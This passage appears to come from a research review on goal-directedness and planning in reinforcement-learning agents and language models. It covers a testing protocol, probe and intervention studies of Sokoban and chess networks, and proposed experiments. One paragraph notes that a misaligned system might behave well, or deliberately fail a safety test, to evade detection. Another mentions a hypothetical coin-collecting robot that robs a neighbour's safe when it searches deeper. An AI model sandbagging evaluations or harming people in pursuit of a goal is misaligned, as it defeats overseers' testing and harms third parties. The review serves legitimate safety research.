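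Arghal and colleagues also discuss two related results. Everitt and colleagues (2025) score a language model's goal-directedness relative to its abilities, so that a weak model doesn't get a low score merely because it fails. They found that goal-directedness is distinct from performance. Bellot and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can infer less about an agent's goals when the agent's model of the world differs from the real world.

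### A protocol for testing an agent

When a reward is moved further away, the agent usually has to wait longer and search deeper, and often has to cope with an unfamiliar layout. A designer who wants to know why an agent passes up a later reward should vary these factors one at a time.

1. **Check the basics.** Confirm that the agent can collect the later reward when nothing competes with it. Rotate or relabel the environment and confirm that its choices stay the same.
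2. **Vary the delay.** Keep the decisions themselves simple, for instance by letting the agent choose once and then wait. Find the immediate reward at which it is indifferent, at three or more delays. A constant ratio from one step of delay to the next points to exponential discounting, a ratio that rises towards 1 to hyperbolic discounting, and a sudden fall to zero to a cut-off.
3. **Vary the planning budget.** Keep the delay fixed and let the agent search deeper or sample more futures. If that isn't possible, make the route easier to find without making it shorter, as in the maze with two stars. With a language model, count the reasoning tokens it actually uses, because an effort setting may barely change them.
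4. **Vary the environment.** Keep the delay and the budget fixed, and separate the goals that went together in training. Move the coin, make the keys useless, or make the usual target nearly worthless.

Consider four agents that all take 1 now over a reward that the designer values at 3, five steps later. The designer's γ is 0.95. The three tests separate them:

| Why the agent takes the 1 | Later reward moved to one step away | Deeper search | Immediate reward cut to 0.1 |
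|---|---|---|---|
| It plans with γₚ = 0.7 | Switches | Still takes the 1 | Switches |
| Its search stops after four steps | Switches | Switches | Takes the 0.1 |
| It values the later reward at 1, with γ = 0.99 | Still takes the 1 | Still takes the 1 | Switches |
| It learned to take the nearest reward | Still takes the 1 | Still takes the 1 | Takes the 0.1 |

More search can also make a well-behaved agent behave badly, as with the coin robot that robbed the neighbour's safe. The designer should therefore run the planning-budget test where the agent can do no harm.

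A real agent may have several of these faults at once. If an agent is both impatient and shallow, searching deeper might not change its behaviour until the delay is also shortened, so the designer should test some combinations of changes. Each combination needs enough trials to measure how often a noisy agent chooses each option, especially because sparse data can make an agent look short-sighted.

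Rathnam and colleagues proved that an impatient agent makes the same choices as one that plans with a suitably blurred model, so the protocol can't distinguish between them.

The protocol also assumes that the agent behaves in the tests as it would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its purposes. Repeating the tests would not expose such a system, because it could choose the same way every time.

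## Can planning and goals be found inside the network?

Researchers have found plans inside trained networks and have changed what the networks do by editing those plans. They have had much less success finding goals, and apparently nobody has checked whether a limit on planning changes the goal a network learns.

Internal evidence matters because a stored habit and a plan can produce the same behaviour in familiar surroundings.

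### Probes and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a linear probe to predict some fact from these numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. If a probe can predict the coin robot's next three turns while the robot is still at the door, the activations contain information about those turns. Researchers often also train the same kind of probe on the raw input, to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself.

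A probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers test whether the network uses it with a causal intervention, changing some activations while the network runs and checking whether its output changes as predicted. They may add a pattern taken from the probe, set some activations to zero, or copy in activations from a run on a slightly different input (activation patching).

### Plans in a Sokoban network

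The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in search routine or model of the game. Their main network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

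In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave a Sokoban-playing agent extra thinking steps by showing it the opening position several times before it could move. Six of these steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and the gains were larger on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. More computation alone corrected this short-sighted play, so on these levels the agent was pursuing its objective badly, not pursuing a different one.

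The agent had also learned to gain time to think by walking in circles. It often did this near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. For every square on the board, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square. In the second layer, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions, where 1 is perfect. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0.31 for one direction and zero for the other three. The predictions also became more accurate during thinking steps, as expected if the network was improving a plan.

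Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Adding these patterns in the third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases when walking and 80.6% when pushing a box. Random patterns of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

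Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, and their results show why a probe is not enough. Their probe for the agent's own movements scored 72.3%, but interventions based on it produced the intended move only 7.1% of the time. For box movements, the figures were 86.4% and 49.3%. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes and work out the agent's movements from there. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually made a better plan and followed it. The intervention had changed the plan but not whatever leads the network to select good plans.

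### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, which are grids of numbers that correspond to the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square usually means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

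The network builds a plan in roughly four stages, which overlap:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns mainly when it can't go on.
3. Walls produce negative values. These spread back along a path that has hit a dead end and erase it, so another path can grow.
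4. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers confirmed the third stage by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

This is good evidence of a learned planner. In their earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The later account does include competing paths, but how the network chooses between them only loosely resembles comparing values.

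### Look-ahead in chess and in language models

Early evidence of look-ahead came from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose neural network was not trained for research. The program normally combines this network with a search routine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without search on about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved. A probe could predict the player's second move from the current position with 92% accuracy. Activation patching in one layer, on the square where that second move would land, reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the evidence to positions up to seven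 moves ahead and found that the network considers more than one line of play.

Language models also prepare for words they have not yet written. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before it begins a line of verse, and that these words affect how it writes the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found similar signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, where the model represents the final word in advance, from backward planning, where the model chooses earlier words to lead up to it. Writing "an" because "elephant" is coming is a simple case of backward planning.

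Other evidence of planning is weaker. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), interventions on the larger Qwen-3 models changed the rhyme word at the end of a line. The researchers then removed that word and had the unaltered model complete the line. It returned to the original rhyme word nearly 60% of the time, so the earlier words in the line did little to lead up to the new one.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. But patching those activations had a real effect only in Gemma-3-27B. It did almost nothing in the other models, which kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. This seems to conflict with *What's the plan?*, where interventions worked in every model. One possible explanation is that adding a strong pattern can push a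 model towards a new rhyme even at a place it doesn't normally rely on.

### Has anyone found a goal apart from the plan?

A plan to push a box left doesn't reveal the goal it serves. To find a goal, researchers would need to identify something that ranks outcomes and that the network uses to choose between plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues first looked in the Sokoban network for the value of each plan. A probe explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's own estimate of its future reward, but the probe was probably just counting the squares that the agent planned to step on. When the researchers examined smaller parts of the network, they found no sign of separate values for separate plans.

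Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a network that had learned this reward exactly should value a short path above a long one. In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by planting two half-built paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer path, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by at least 0.6. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one.

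The network therefore seems to favour whichever path connects first. In normal play that is usually the shorter path, because it takes less time to build, so the agent acts as if it cared about path length. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. But the network may instead have no separate preference about length and rely on a search shortcut that nearly always saves steps. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because it tests how the network chooses a path to a target, not how much it values the target. In slides about the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers claim only to have found "sort of a value function".

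*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that act more like a destination, because they track where the cheese is in a maze. By editing them, the researchers could send the agent towards other squares without writing a new route. But moving the real cheese worked better than editing the channels, which means that other parts of the network also track it. Knowing where the cheese is also differs from wanting it, since an agent that avoided cheese would need the same information.

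The chess network can find a winning plan and still prefer another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was different. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured cautious moves, and the solutions usually involved a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

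Leela's designers gave the network a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher for the winning move than for the move the network chose, so the caution went against both the plan and the network's own estimate of value. A habit that suits most positions explains the caution as well as a rival goal of staying safe does. The full program solved the puzzles when it had enough search, as we would expect if the network were pursuing the right goal badly.

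Arghal and colleagues use probes to decode a language model's internal map of a grid, then ask whether its moves make sense given that map. This could help separate a mistaken belief from an unwanted goal. For instance, if a model takes a detour to get a useless key, its map might show a locked door that isn't there.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that such methods can ever establish whether a network has goals. It argues that researchers can only probe for goals they have thought of, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Having to think of the goals first is a real limitation, but it matters less when researchers want to know which of two specified goals a network follows.

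### Networks trained under different limits

Several studies have varied how much a network can plan, but they did not compare the networks' goals. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a smaller Sokoban network that runs a single layer once per move. It also formed plans, but they were less reliable far ahead. Bush and colleagues compared a network that runs one layer nine times per move with one that runs nine layers once. Both formed plans. With five thinking steps, the one-layer network solved an extra 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels and the nine-layer network solved an extra 5.3%.

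In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues varied the penalty for standing still, which gives the agent time to think, between 0.05 and 0.1, while keeping the penalty for moving at 0.1. When the penalty for standing still was lower, the agent did it more often and walked in circles less. This is close to the computation penalty that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, but ordinary Sokoban has no obvious proxy that a lower or higher penalty for thinking could have favoured.

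*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that discounting can change how a network learns to search when some goal locations are more common than others. Discounting affects the search here, but the reward still comes only from reaching the goal.

The test that would suit a reasoning penalty in language models could also work in Sokoban. Suppose pushing every box onto a target opens an exit, and only leaving through the exit earns a reward. In training, a network whose goal is to leave and one whose goal is to put boxes on targets would both push the boxes first. In the test levels, the exit is already open, so the first network should walk out while the second stays to push boxes.

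The networks would differ in only one limit, such as the number of times they run per move. Researchers would compare networks with equal success on ordinary levels, so that a difference in skill could not pass for a difference in goal, and would test each with little thinking time and with the same generous amount:

| What the limit did in training | Test with little thinking time | Test with ample thinking time |
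|---|---|---|
| It only weakened the search | Often pushes boxes first | Walks out |
| It favoured boxes as a goal | Pushes boxes first | Still pushes boxes first |
| It favoured a habit of pushing boxes | Pushes boxes first | Still pushes boxes first |

Blocking the usual route to a target could distinguish the last two cases, because a probe should then find a new plan only in a network whose goal is boxes.

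Giving networks equal thinking time does not guarantee that they plan equally, as the gain of only 0.8% shows. Researchers would first have to confirm that each network does better on ordinary levels when it has more time. If some networks did not improve, researchers could give all of them the same further training with a larger budget, though that training might change their goals.

Researchers could train a separate set of networks with different discount factors. They would need to choose the distances carefully, because a network that discounts future rewards heavily might push a nearby box before walking to a distant exit even if it valued both correctly.

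The strongest result would come from changing the network's goal. Researchers would look for activations that distinguish networks heading for the exit from networks heading for the boxes, and change only those activations. If a network then built a complete new plan to reach the exit, including in levels it had never seen, they would have found a goal that its planner uses. In the Sokoban experiments so far, researchers have had to edit the plan directly.
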